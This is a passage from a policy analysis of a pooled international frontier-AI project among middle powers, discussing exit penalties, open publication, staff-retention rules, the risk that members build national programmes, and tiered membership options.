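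Exit penalties can keep a hesitant member in, but may make one that leaves anyway more determined to build its own programme. If France left a pooled AI project and forfeited tens of billions of euros, French politicians could cite the loss as a reason not to depend on foreigners, as Iranian officials did after the Eurodif dispute. In the *m* × *a* model, the penalty would reduce *a* by taking away money and computers, but would also raise *m*. Yugoslavia's departure from CERN suggests a further limit, since a state that leaves because it is short of money has little that a penalty could take away from a national programme.

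Open publication would not block either route, but it could reduce the advantage of the pool's former staff, because outsiders can quickly reproduce a published method, as they did DeepSeek's. Engineers who went home would bring only their tacit knowledge and whatever the project had not yet published. Many researchers would like to work at a project that published openly. Members' treasuries might be less keen, because states that had paid nothing would receive the same papers, as would the American and Chinese labs. CERN's members have much less to lose from publishing.

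### The conflict between the aims

A member that joins to build domestic skill will resist any rule that prevents it from keeping some of that skill. The seven founders of EFAI have said they want start-ups and talent in Europe, so a long waiting period or a ban on founding competitors would work against that aim. The members of MacAskill's project would give up their own frontier training in exchange for safety, influence and a share of the profits. They could accept much stricter rules if they trusted the project to deliver these benefits.

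Strict rules could also backfire by keeping states out. In the earlier example, each of the six states had a 10 per cent chance of a successful national programme if it stayed outside, and an 8 per cent chance if it joined a pool that lasted. If strict rules on staff lowered the chance for members to 6 per cent and all six states still joined, the average number of national programmes would fall from 0.48 to 0.36. If three refused to join, the pool would lose half its members and the average would return to 0.48. The states that refused would probably be those keenest on a national programme, so one or two refusals might be enough to cancel the benefit.

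The likelihood of a break-up changes this calculation. If the pool collapsed, a state that had joined under the looser rules would have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with a national programme. The chance would be perhaps 15 per cent for a state that had joined under the stricter rules and 10 per cent for one that had never joined. Strict rules would then lead to fewer national programmes, however many states had refused to join because of them. Founders therefore have the most reason to insist on strict rules when they doubt that the project will last, but the same doubts make members most likely to want trained engineers of their own.

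Abecassis and colleagues expect researchers to join partly to serve "their homelands", and Leicht hopes for founders with some patriotic loyalty to the middle powers. Such people might accept lower pay than an American lab would offer, which the project badly needs, but they are also the most likely to return home if their own government later asks them to build a national system. MacAskill hopes that an international project will attract people who would hesitate to work for a single government, and make them more willing to accept strict security. These recruits might be less interested in a national programme.

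A pool could reduce the conflict by sharing its methods with members' companies after a delay of perhaps a year. National firms would gain real skill, but they would always be learning how the previous generation of models was built. That might satisfy a government that only wanted a capable industry and a dependable model, but it would not satisfy one that wanted its own frontier system. The faster the field moved, the less useful the delayed methods would be to either government.

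States could also be allowed to choose how much to take part. Abecassis and colleagues would allow some countries to be research partners instead of founding members, and Leicht would let some pay for guaranteed access without full membership. States that mainly wanted a model nobody could switch off could then have a black box, while an inner group of members trained the staff and accepted the exit penalties. The inner group would need the strictest terms, because its members would have the trained engineers, the data centres and probably the national champions. But losing them would also harm the project most, so they would be best able to negotiate weaker terms.
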